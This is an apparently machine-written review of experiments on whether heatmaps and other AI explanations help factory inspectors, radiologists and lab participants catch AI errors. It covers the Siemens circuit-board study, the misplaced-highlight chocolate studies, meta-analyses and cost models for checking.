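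Short experiments on other tasks have found that people perform worse unaided after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for reading comprehension solved 76% of the problems after losing access to it, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their assisted scores overstated how well they would do alone. These experiments are more relevant to trainees than to veteran inspectors.

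*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) rates the evidence of skill loss in medicine as an early signal from a single study. The review does not include the Norwegian study, whose results further weaken the case for a general loss among experienced people. Measuring assisted and unassisted performance separately, as Sánchez recommends, is still a reasonable precaution.

A plant can track how well workers detect defects without AI by having them judge a set of boards unaided before launch, then equally difficult sets every three months. Inspectors on a line without AI can serve as a comparison, in case the products or cameras have changed. If workers get worse at detecting defects unaided, the plant can schedule regular practice.

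Other industries already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in 90 days. No comparable figure exists for inspectors, so a plant has to use its own test results to decide how much practice they need.

Improving the AI could make practice more important. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors, while one with a weaker checker detects 86.8%. But the organisation with the better checker no longer finds practice worth paying for. When its checker first fails, its people detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. These numbers come from a model, but the incentive to cut practice is easy to recognise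 in a factory.

### Checklists and experiments

A plant may also have to convince an auditor or customer that its human check works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. An auditor can go through a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much. Or researchers can run an experiment to see whether people detect wrong outputs and overrule them.

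Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a plant can satisfy every item even if its workers catch no errors. For example, a plant could satisfy the item about overtrust by providing training and instructions, but Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review which found that these had not prevented people, including experts, from following faulty automated advice. Experiments provide direct evidence, but they require specialists, the results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them.

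Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But this would miss the dangerous case, where the checklist's results look clear but are misleading. It would be better to use checklists to record what the plant has provided and experiments to test what people can do with it.

| Claim | Checklist evidence | Test |
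|---|---|---|
| Workers can stop the line | The station has a stop button | Run a drill with the same fault on several boards and time the response |
| Workers can overrule the AI | The screen has a "good" and a "defective" button | Trace the last 50 boards on which a worker overruled the AI |
| Workers know what the model is approved for | They have attended training | Present a batch from an unapproved product |
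| Workers resist wrong outputs | Someone has warned them about overreliance | Measure the overruling rate on seeded items |

How long an experiment takes depends on the job. If inspectors spend five seconds on each board, testing two versions of a screen with 600 boards each takes less than two hours of their time in total, although establishing the boards' true condition takes more work. A plant could repeat such a trial after every major model update or new product, and whenever results on seeded cases fall below a set limit.

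When a pump diagnosis takes ten minutes, collecting 150 decisions about wrong warnings for each of two screens would take 50 hours, not counting decisions about correct warnings. Few plants have that many past cases with a confirmed cause. They can replay the cases they have and look for serious failures, such as technicians dismissing a warning that preceded a breakdown. A dozen cases can reveal that a screen is bad, but they are too few to show that it improves decisions.

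## What inspection experiments found

Workers at a Siemens factory found more defects when the AI's score came with a heatmap. In a simulated chocolate factory, people found many more faults when a highlight was in the right place, and missed many more when it was in the wrong place.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues had 48 workers in Zug, Switzerland, each judge the same 200 photographs of circuit boards. The workers averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. All the workers saw the AI's quality score and a photograph of a good board for comparison. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

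| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The difference in speed was not significant.

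On average, a worker with only the score approved about five defective boards and rejected about eight good ones. A worker with the heatmap approved two defective boards and rejected fewer than one good one. The heatmap prevented about ten mistakes per worker, nearly all of them cases where the worker would have overruled the AI when it was right. Only about half a mistake per worker was prevented by catching more of the AI's own errors, because the AI made so few.

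Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. A worker who rejected every board with a score below 90 would have made five mistakes instead of thirteen. The researchers hadn't told the workers how accurate the AI was, so a plant might get part of the heatmaps' benefit just by telling its workers. But this missing information could not explain why 73% of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI, since they had to correct some of its errors to do so.

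The evidence on those errors is limited. Although workers made 9,600 assessments, the AI was wrong about only five boards (three false alarms and two misses), according to the supplement by Senoner and colleagues. Workers with only the score overruled about 95 of 110 wrong outputs, and those with heatmaps overruled about 126 of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but the test accounts for variation among workers but not among errors. The result could have been different with five other errors, perhaps ones with less helpful heatmaps.

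The researchers left eight of the 56 workers out of the analysis. Six had run out of time, five of them in the group without heatmaps. Including all eight hardly changes the gain in balanced accuracy, which becomes 8.1 points. But with one alternative set of exclusions, the gain in defects found falls from 11.0 to 8.6 points and could be due to chance.

The team also repeated the task online with 430 people who were not inspectors, some of whom had no AI support. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. Heatmaps raised the share of wrong AI outputs that people overruled from 65.8% to 79.1%. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on years of factory experience. Because the boards and the AI were the same, the experiment doesn't show whether heatmaps help people catch other AI errors. The online participants would also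 have done better by following the AI every time.

### Lung lesions on X-rays

In a parallel experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, as seven did. Again, all participants saw a score and about half also saw a heatmap. The AI was much less accurate than the one at Siemens. Its balanced accuracy was 82.2%, and it missed two of the seven lesions.

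Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps and those with only the score both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Those with heatmaps wrongly reported a lesion on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about 14 for those with only the score.

Radiologists accepted right outputs more often with heatmaps (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). The researchers report no significance test for the second difference. Even if all 565 decisions about wrong outputs were independent, it would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. Still, the result does not suggest that heatmaps helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. The heatmaps seem to have made radiologists more willing to follow the AI, which helped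 overall because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. That benefit would shrink if a model became less accurate after launch.

### Explaining the score or guiding the search

Senoner and colleagues produced the Siemens heatmap with a simple model that compared each photograph with photographs of good boards and turned the similarity into a score from 0 to 100. The heatmap coloured the areas that differed most from a good board, so it was close to what the score measured and probably fairly faithful, although the researchers report no deletion test.

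It also showed workers where the board differed from the reference photograph, while workers without it had to find the difference by eye. Both groups saw the same score, but a score of 62 doesn't show where to look. The location was new information, and may have been all that workers needed.

The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because no group saw a plain arrow or box in the same place. It also did not test whether workers understood the score any better. In a questionnaire afterwards, workers with heatmaps rated the statement that the system "provides clear explanations for its outputs" 5.0 out of 7 on average, and workers who had received no explanations rated it 4.6.

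If a plant's only goal is to find more defects, it may not matter which account is right. But if the heatmap mainly guided the search, the Siemens result supports showing people where to look and provides little evidence about sensor attributions or written reasons. Guiding the search can also send people to the wrong place.

That risk was harder to judge for the X-rays. Their heatmaps came from Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that this combination did no better than random order on wafer maps, though that result may not apply to X-rays. Senoner and colleagues compared their heatmaps with those from two other methods on the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged, and the average correlations were 0.92 and 0.63. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all the methods could highlight an area that the model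 hardly used.

### Chocolate bars and misplaced highlights

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023; journal version 2024), Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld deliberately put highlights in the wrong place. They simulated a chocolate factory at the Dresden University of Technology and ran two experiments, each with 30 people from the university's participant pool.

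Participants saw a mould of 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of them was faulty. Beforehand, they read whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had reported one. The researchers, not a real AI, wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes, so they could control how often each was wrong.

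The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some of which were very easy to see. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind, and evenly lit chocolate. Its results are therefore easier to interpret:

| Mould and AI output | Moulds per person | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flagged, box on the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty, flagged, box elsewhere | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
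| Faulty, not flagged | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Intact, flagged | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Intact, not flagged | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| All moulds | 150 | 24.3% | 12.5% |

The differences in the third, fourth and fifth rows could be due to chance. Without boxes, the first two rows both describe a correct warning with no location. The researchers kept the rows separate to compare matching moulds.

Well-placed boxes almost eliminated missed faults, but misplaced ones nearly doubled them, even though the AI's verdict was correct. Participants saw sound chocolate inside the misplaced box and often concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. They would have been right every time if they had accepted the "faulty" verdict without checking. The misplaced boxes therefore caused underreliance, because people rejected correct verdicts whose explanations were wrong.

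Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was in the wrong place, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, against 75% of trials with no box. Most people searched less, but few stopped searching altogether, and the amount varied widely from person to person.

Müller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants may not have known that a correct output can have a wrong explanation, since nobody had told them how accurate the AI or its boxes were. Or they may have decided that searching 80 more bars wasn't worth the effort. A short instruction, such as "A highlight on a sound joint does not clear the board," could help with the first problem. The second would require more time or a better highlighting method. A plant could try the instruction first, because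 it costs almost nothing, and test it on seeded boards with misplaced heatmaps.

### The break-even point

These results make it possible to estimate how often highlights can be misplaced before they do more harm than good. The calculation covers only faulty moulds that the AI flagged correctly. Well-placed boxes reduced errors by 32.7 − 1.9 = 30.8 percentage points, and misplaced ones increased them by 54.1 − 29.3 = 24.8 points. If *p* is the share of boxes that are misplaced, the benefit and the harm are equal when

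(1 − *p*) × 30.8 = *p* × 24.8

*p* = 30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8) = 0.55

Boxes would therefore reduce the number of missed faults as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes were in the wrong place. In the experiment, 15 of the 85 boxes (18%) were in the wrong place.

| Share of boxes misplaced | Missed per 100 flagged faults, without boxes | Missed with boxes | Of these, missed where the box was misplaced |
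|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 32 | 7 | 5 |
| 30% | 32 | 18 | 16 |
| 55% | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| 80% | 30 | 44 | 43 |

In the first experiment, the benefit was 14.3 points and the harm 10.2, so the break-even point was similar, at 58%. Harder faults roughly doubled both the benefit and the harm, which left their ratio almost unchanged.

The figure depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is that people would behave the same way however often the boxes were wrong. If more than half of the boxes were misplaced, workers would soon notice and pay less attention to them, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. If only one box in a hundred were misplaced, workers might trust the boxes so much that they hardly searched elsewhere. Each misplaced box would then do more harm than in the experiment, although there would be few of them. Müller and colleagues cite earlier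 research in which people made more mistakes with a wrong cue when the cues were usually reliable.

The calculation also assumes that all missed faults are equally serious and that faults with misplaced boxes are about as easy to see as the others. It leaves out faults that the AI doesn't flag. People missed 7.8 percentage points more of these when boxes were in use, which would add about one missed fault per 150 moulds if the difference is real.

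In one laboratory task, heatmaps stopped being useful at an error rate of 55%. They can do serious damage at much lower rates, so a plant should not treat 55% as acceptable.

### New misses inside a lower total

In the second chocolate experiment, each participant saw 85 correctly flagged faults per version. They missed about 27 of them without boxes and about nine with boxes.

| | Missed without boxes | Missed with boxes |
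|---|---|---|
| 70 faults with a well-placed box | 22.9 | 1.3 |
| 15 faults with a misplaced box | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Total | 27.3 | 9.4 |

Total misses fell by two-thirds, but misses among the 15 faults with misplaced boxes rose from four to eight and made up 86% of the new total.

The researchers spread their misplaced boxes at random, but a real heatmap method may repeatedly fail on the same kind of fault, such as cracks beside a shiny connector that it always highlights. More boards with such cracks would then reach customers after the plant introduced heatmaps, even as the overall figures improved. If the cracks were dangerous, the harm could outweigh the improvement. At the experiment's rates, boxes prevented 21.6 misses per person and caused 3.7, so they would do more harm than good if missing a fault with a misplaced box were about six times as harmful as missing any other fault.

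A plant can check for this by having someone mark the true defect on a few hundred correctly flagged boards and counting, for each type of defect, how often the heatmap's strongest colour lies elsewhere. If this happens unusually often for one type, the station could hide the heatmap for boards with the affected component, or send them for an electrical test.

### Why the results differ

| | Siemens boards | Chest X-rays | Chocolate, second experiment |
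|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 factory workers | 113 radiologists | 30 people from a university pool |
| Share of items with a defect | 14% | 14% | 67% |
| Time allowed per item | About 10 s on average | 42 s on average | 5 s at most |
| Wrong AI outputs | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Highlight | Difference from good boards | Grad-CAM | Box placed by hand |
| Misplaced highlights | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 18% of correctly flagged faults |

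The Siemens and chocolate results are compatible. Correctly placed boxes in the chocolate experiment helped even more than the Siemens heatmaps did. The Siemens figures are averages over all the heatmaps the software produced, and most of these were probably well placed, since workers did so well with them. The Siemens experiment can't show how workers would have done with a batch of badly placed heatmaps.

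Expertise is a less likely explanation for the difference, because heatmaps also helped the online volunteers do the Siemens task. Expertise could still affect how people respond to a misplaced highlight. An inspector who knows where a certain board usually fails might check that spot whatever the heatmap shows, while a student looking at 81 identical bars has no such habit.

Time probably mattered too. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes for the whole set, so they could spend longer on a doubtful board. They typically needed only about half that time. The chocolate participants could see each item for at most five seconds, and without a box, they took more than three seconds to judge the hardest faults. A worker on a fast line is closer to the chocolate participants' situation.

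Healthy chests also vary much more than good circuit boards or chocolate bars, which may explain why heatmaps didn't help radiologists catch errors. Good boards or bars look nearly the same, so a quick look at the highlighted spot is usually enough to tell whether there is a defect. This is why false alarms did no harm in the chocolate experiment. Participants looked at the box, saw an intact bar and moved on, a full second faster than without the box. On an X-ray, a shadow may look suspicious simply because it is highlighted. Müller and colleagues note that in earlier studies with ambiguous images, such as military terrain, false cues often led people to report targets that weren't there.

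This distinction helps in deciding where to use heatmaps in a factory. They suit missing components, wrong parts and clear breaks, where a worker can easily check the highlighted spot. A faint shadow in an X-ray of a casting is more like a lung lesion, and a heatmap could lead a worker to accept a false alarm there.

Defects were also far more common in all three experiments than on most production lines. Senoner and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their comparison, because both groups saw the same images. That is fair, but inspectors who see one defect in a hundred boards may come to rely on a blank heatmap as proof that a board is good, and none of the experiments tested this.

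### Deciding how bad a fault looks

Some inspection decisions have no single right answer, such as whether a blemish is bad enough to discard the product. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll (2025) showed people faulty chocolate bars and asked them to keep or discard each one. In half of the trials, a heatmap highlighted the areas that had led an AI to judge the bar faulty.

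Heatmaps had no overall effect on how much chocolate people discarded, but people discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. This is likely because a broad patch of colour makes a faint flaw look worse, while colour over a small flaw makes it less striking. The shifts appeared only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image. The result is preliminary because the conference abstract doesn't state how many people took part or how large the shifts were.

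A plant that inspects for cosmetic defects has reason to take it seriously anyway, because two opposite shifts can cancel out in the total number of rejects. A thin outline, as on the proposed board-inspection screen, doesn't cover the flaw. Inspectors should also have reference photographs of the worst blemish each customer will accept, so that they judge the flaw by those rather than by the strength of the colour.

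### Earlier trials and the missing replications

The chocolate experiments belong to a three-decade-old line of research on visual cues. Müller and colleagues summarise studies in which circles, frames or arrows marked possible targets in mammograms, luggage scans and other images. Accurate cues usually helped, but misplaced ones made people overlook targets elsewhere. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients with cancer were cancer-free.

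In one mammography study, closed circles around suspected tumours helped readers find the tumours inside them more than broken circles did, but made readers worse at finding tumours outside the circles. In another, cues helped less able readers but made the most able ones worse. At Siemens, heatmaps made workers' results more alike, which could mean that the weaker inspectors gained most. A plant should therefore check whether its best inspectors do as well with heatmaps as without them.

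Products can also have more than one fault. In another chocolate study from the Dresden group, a small number of participants stopped looking for other faults once the system highlighted one. This doesn't matter if a single fault is enough to scrap the item, but a repair technician might fix the highlighted joint and send the board back with a second bad one.

A search found no repeat of the Siemens experiment at another factory, though one may exist. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is the closest recent work, and Feuerriegel also worked on the Siemens experiment. One of its seven scenarios reuses the Siemens circuit-board heatmap. The 128 participants saw various explanations with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised their ratings of how well they understood the AI by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust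 by 0.26 points.

Truss and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more defects, so their study is not evidence for or against the Siemens result. A proper replication would use another factory's boards and many more than five AI errors. It should also include a group that sees a plain box instead of the heatmap, and some naturally misplaced highlights, because the original experiment tested neither.

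## What experiments on other tasks found and when explanations help

Few experiments on AI explanations involve factory inspection, but researchers have run dozens on other tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting people's incomes. On average, people who saw explanations did hardly any better than people who saw only the AI's output. Explanations seem to have helped most when people could use them to check an output quickly.

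### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified items and each answer was either right or wrong. He compared groups by the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). If inspectors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 equals five percentage points.

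| AI with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI without explanations, studies at low risk of bias | – | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

An effect of 0.52 would move a person from the middle of the unsupported group to about its 70th percentile, while an effect of 0.09 would move a person from the middle of the group with AI output alone to about its 54th. Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's answers.

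Even the small added benefit is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they might have reported results selectively. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and could be due to chance.

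Chance could explain about half of the variation between these results, and five of the 68 comparisons caused most of the rest. Without those five, the results were fairly consistent and the average hardly changed, so the typical effect seems to be small.

Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit or a harm of similar size. A supplier cannot cite this research as evidence that one type is generally better.

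The analysis also measures only accuracy, which can rise while people get worse at catching errors. For example, an explanation might lead people to accept 90% of right outputs instead of 80%, but overrule only 30% of wrong ones instead of 50%.

| Share of AI outputs that are right | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 84% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

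In every row, people behave the same way and the explanation makes them worse at catching errors. Yet an experiment with an accurate model would show a clear improvement.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to test whether people with AI do better than either would alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

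Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. This evidence about explanations is weaker than Haag's because it comes largely from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, while Haag compared groups within the same study.

It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

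| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation is more useful to inspectors who know the product well than to people who are nearly guessing.

### Testing the output or being persuaded by it

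Supporters of explanations can argue that the averages come largely from tasks where people couldn't check the AI's answer. Several experiments asked whether a defendant would commit another crime, and a list of the factors that influenced the AI's prediction can't show whether it will come true. But an inspector can see the solder joint and knows what a crack looks like. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung. A radiologist would immediately see a reason to doubt the diagnosis, while an online volunteer might not know where the lung ends.

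The opposing view is that explanations mainly persuade people. An explanation of a wrong output is still an argument for that output, and people may find the explanation convincing whether or not they can judge it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which explanations with no useful information raised trust nearly as much as real ones.

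The best-known evidence for this view comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noticed that in earlier studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it would look like an improvement. They therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was 84% accurate at judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and 65% accurate on logic questions from a law-school admission test. Of the 1,626 people they recruited online, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument.

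With the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either. In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

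Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily recognise the AI's mistakes in this task and learned to rely on it less. An unconvincing explanation may even have helped them. This result fits the supporters' argument, since people resisted persuasion when they could tell the answer was wrong.

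The researchers also tried showing evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with these uncertain outputs less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an output improves accuracy only if the person can work out the right answer.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Fok and Weld propose that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the output. In their example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review don't let a person verify the output this way, because they may all be positive even though the reviewer hated the film. The person still has to read the whole review.

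Some explanations can also help people confirm an answer but not rule it out. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it has none. Likewise, a heatmap on a visible crack can confirm that a board is defective, but a heatmap on a sound joint doesn't show that the rest of the board is good. In the chocolate-mould experiment, people often seemed to conclude that the rest of a mould was good when the heatmap highlighted a sound area.

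The explanation also has to address the question the person is trying to answer. If the AI picks one exit as having the shortest route, showing only that route doesn't help much, because the person needs to compare it with the routes to the other exits. Similarly, an explanation of a recommended digester temperature doesn't help much unless it also shows what other temperatures would probably do.

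Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that five involved explanations that let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but the researchers classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. One of the five successes is also uncertain. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same quiz experiment among those where people with AI did not beat the AI alone. Testing the theory requires experiments that directly vary how much effort checking takes.

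### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five such experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a careful check would always expose the error.

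| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route against answer only, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route against answer only, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route against answer only, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route against written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents against 1 cent per correct maze, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

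These are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

In the easy maze, people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the route, and the explanation made no clear difference. In the hard maze, a grid of 50 by 50 cells, the explanation reduced overreliance. Its format also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but were tedious to follow, and people who had them relied on wrong answers about as much as people with no explanation.

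In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. A larger bonus also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in the medium maze than in the easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

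### Deciding whether a check is worthwhile

A plant can make the same comparison in money. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output, *c* the cost of a check and *d* the chance that the check reveals an error. A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent:

*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

Suppose an X-ray system measures what percentage of each solder joint is voids, and wrongly passes or fails 4% of joints. Each error costs €200 if nobody notices it, and a worker's time costs €0.60 a minute. These figures are invented.

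| What the worker does | Time | Cost of time | Errors found | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the verdict | None | €0 | 0% | €8.00 | €8.00 |
| Looks at a heatmap of the joint | 30 s | €0.30 | 10% | €7.20 | €7.50 |
| Checks an outline around each void | 1 min | €0.60 | 80% | €1.60 | €2.20 |
| Measures the voids by hand | 10 min | €6.00 | 95% | €0.40 | €6.40 |

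The heatmap is quick to read but reveals few errors, because a coloured joint doesn't show whether the system has measured the voids correctly. The outlines show this, because the worker can see if one is missing or too large. The calculation doesn't include the cost of correcting the errors found, which is about 20 cents per joint for the outlines.

Measuring by hand is worthwhile only if the system is wrong on more than about 3.2% of joints. Checking the outlines is worthwhile above about 0.4%. If a system is wrong on 1% of joints, a worker should therefore accept its verdicts when it shows only a percentage, but check them when it also shows outlines.

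At an error rate of 0.2%, even the outlines are not worth checking. A worker who accepts the output will occasionally be wrong, but accepting it is still sensible. Fok and Weld make this point by distinguishing "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the output turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the AI could be expected to give the better result. Tests of an explanation should be scored by outcomes, but it is unfair to judge a worker that way over a single missed defect.

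### Results that checking costs don't explain

The Siemens result fits well with the idea that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking the AI. Searching a whole circuit board takes effort, while looking at one highlighted spot takes very little. The same idea predicts that a heatmap will do little for a worker who already knows which joint to inspect, because there is no search to shorten.

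Other results fit the theory less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted route would reduce overreliance in the medium maze, but the experiment did not clearly show this. The interval includes a real benefit, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory. They suggest that the maze wasn't hard enough, but unless they can say in advance how hard a maze must be, the theory could explain almost any result.

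The results on beer reviews and logic questions are a bigger problem for the idea that explanations only change how much effort checking takes. If that were true, people could ignore a useless explanation and do no worse than without it, but explanations tended to make them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Easier checking also cannot explain why, in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people did better with a random heatmap than with the AI's answer alone.

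Persuasion explains both results if a convincing explanation makes people underestimate *q*, the chance of an error. Suppose the X-ray system adds a confident note, and the worker comes to believe the system is wrong on 0.2% of joints when it is actually wrong on 4%. Although the outlines make checking easier, it no longer seems worth a minute, so the worker skips a check that would have saved €5.80 per joint on average.

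The failure with the chocolate moulds was different, because people seem to have treated *d* as much higher than it was. It was close to zero, since they could learn nothing about the other 80 bars from a quick look inside a misplaced box.

### When the worker and the plant have different interests

In the X-ray example, the plant loses €200 when an error gets through, but the worker loses little or nothing. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what can happen then. A worker can do a task by hand, accept the AI's result unchecked, or check it and redo the task after finding an error. The chance of success with a checked AI result is

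success = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *w*

where *a* is the chance that the AI is right, *w* is the chance that the worker is right when doing the task by hand, and *d* is again the chance that a check reveals an error.

In their illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Suppose the worker is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Working by hand then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units to the worker. If manual work takes 1.3 units of effort, the worker does it. If it takes 1.5, the worker accepts the AI's result unchecked, and the success rate drops at once from 75% to 65%. The institution would still prefer manual work, because the ten points are worth 2.6 units to it and its share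 of the effort is only 0.45.

A small change, such as a slightly higher quota, could therefore make inspectors suddenly stop checking, even if none of them is careless or biased. Managers who watch for a gradual decline in checking might miss this.

The model doesn't include explanations, but an explanation that exposed errors with less effort would have the same effect as making the worker better at checking. If checks revealed 60% of the AI's errors, the success rate would be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 81%, better than the AI or the worker alone. If they revealed only 35%, it would be 74%, slightly worse than manual work. The worker might still prefer checking the AI because it takes less effort. Huang and colleagues warn more generally that better checking ability can lower the quality of some workers' results by leading them to give up manual work.

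This is a theoretical result, and real inspectors also care about doing their job well. But the bonus in the maze experiment shows that incentives can affect reliance.

### Written explanations from language models

Generative AI has improved greatly since most of these experiments, so the older averages might no longer apply. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, much the same pattern as in 2024. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

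Compared with working alone, AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The explanations may not have caused this, since those experiments may also have used better models or more suitable tasks, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. The comparison is also with people who had no AI, and a persuasive explanation from an accurate model would improve on their performance without helping anyone catch an error.

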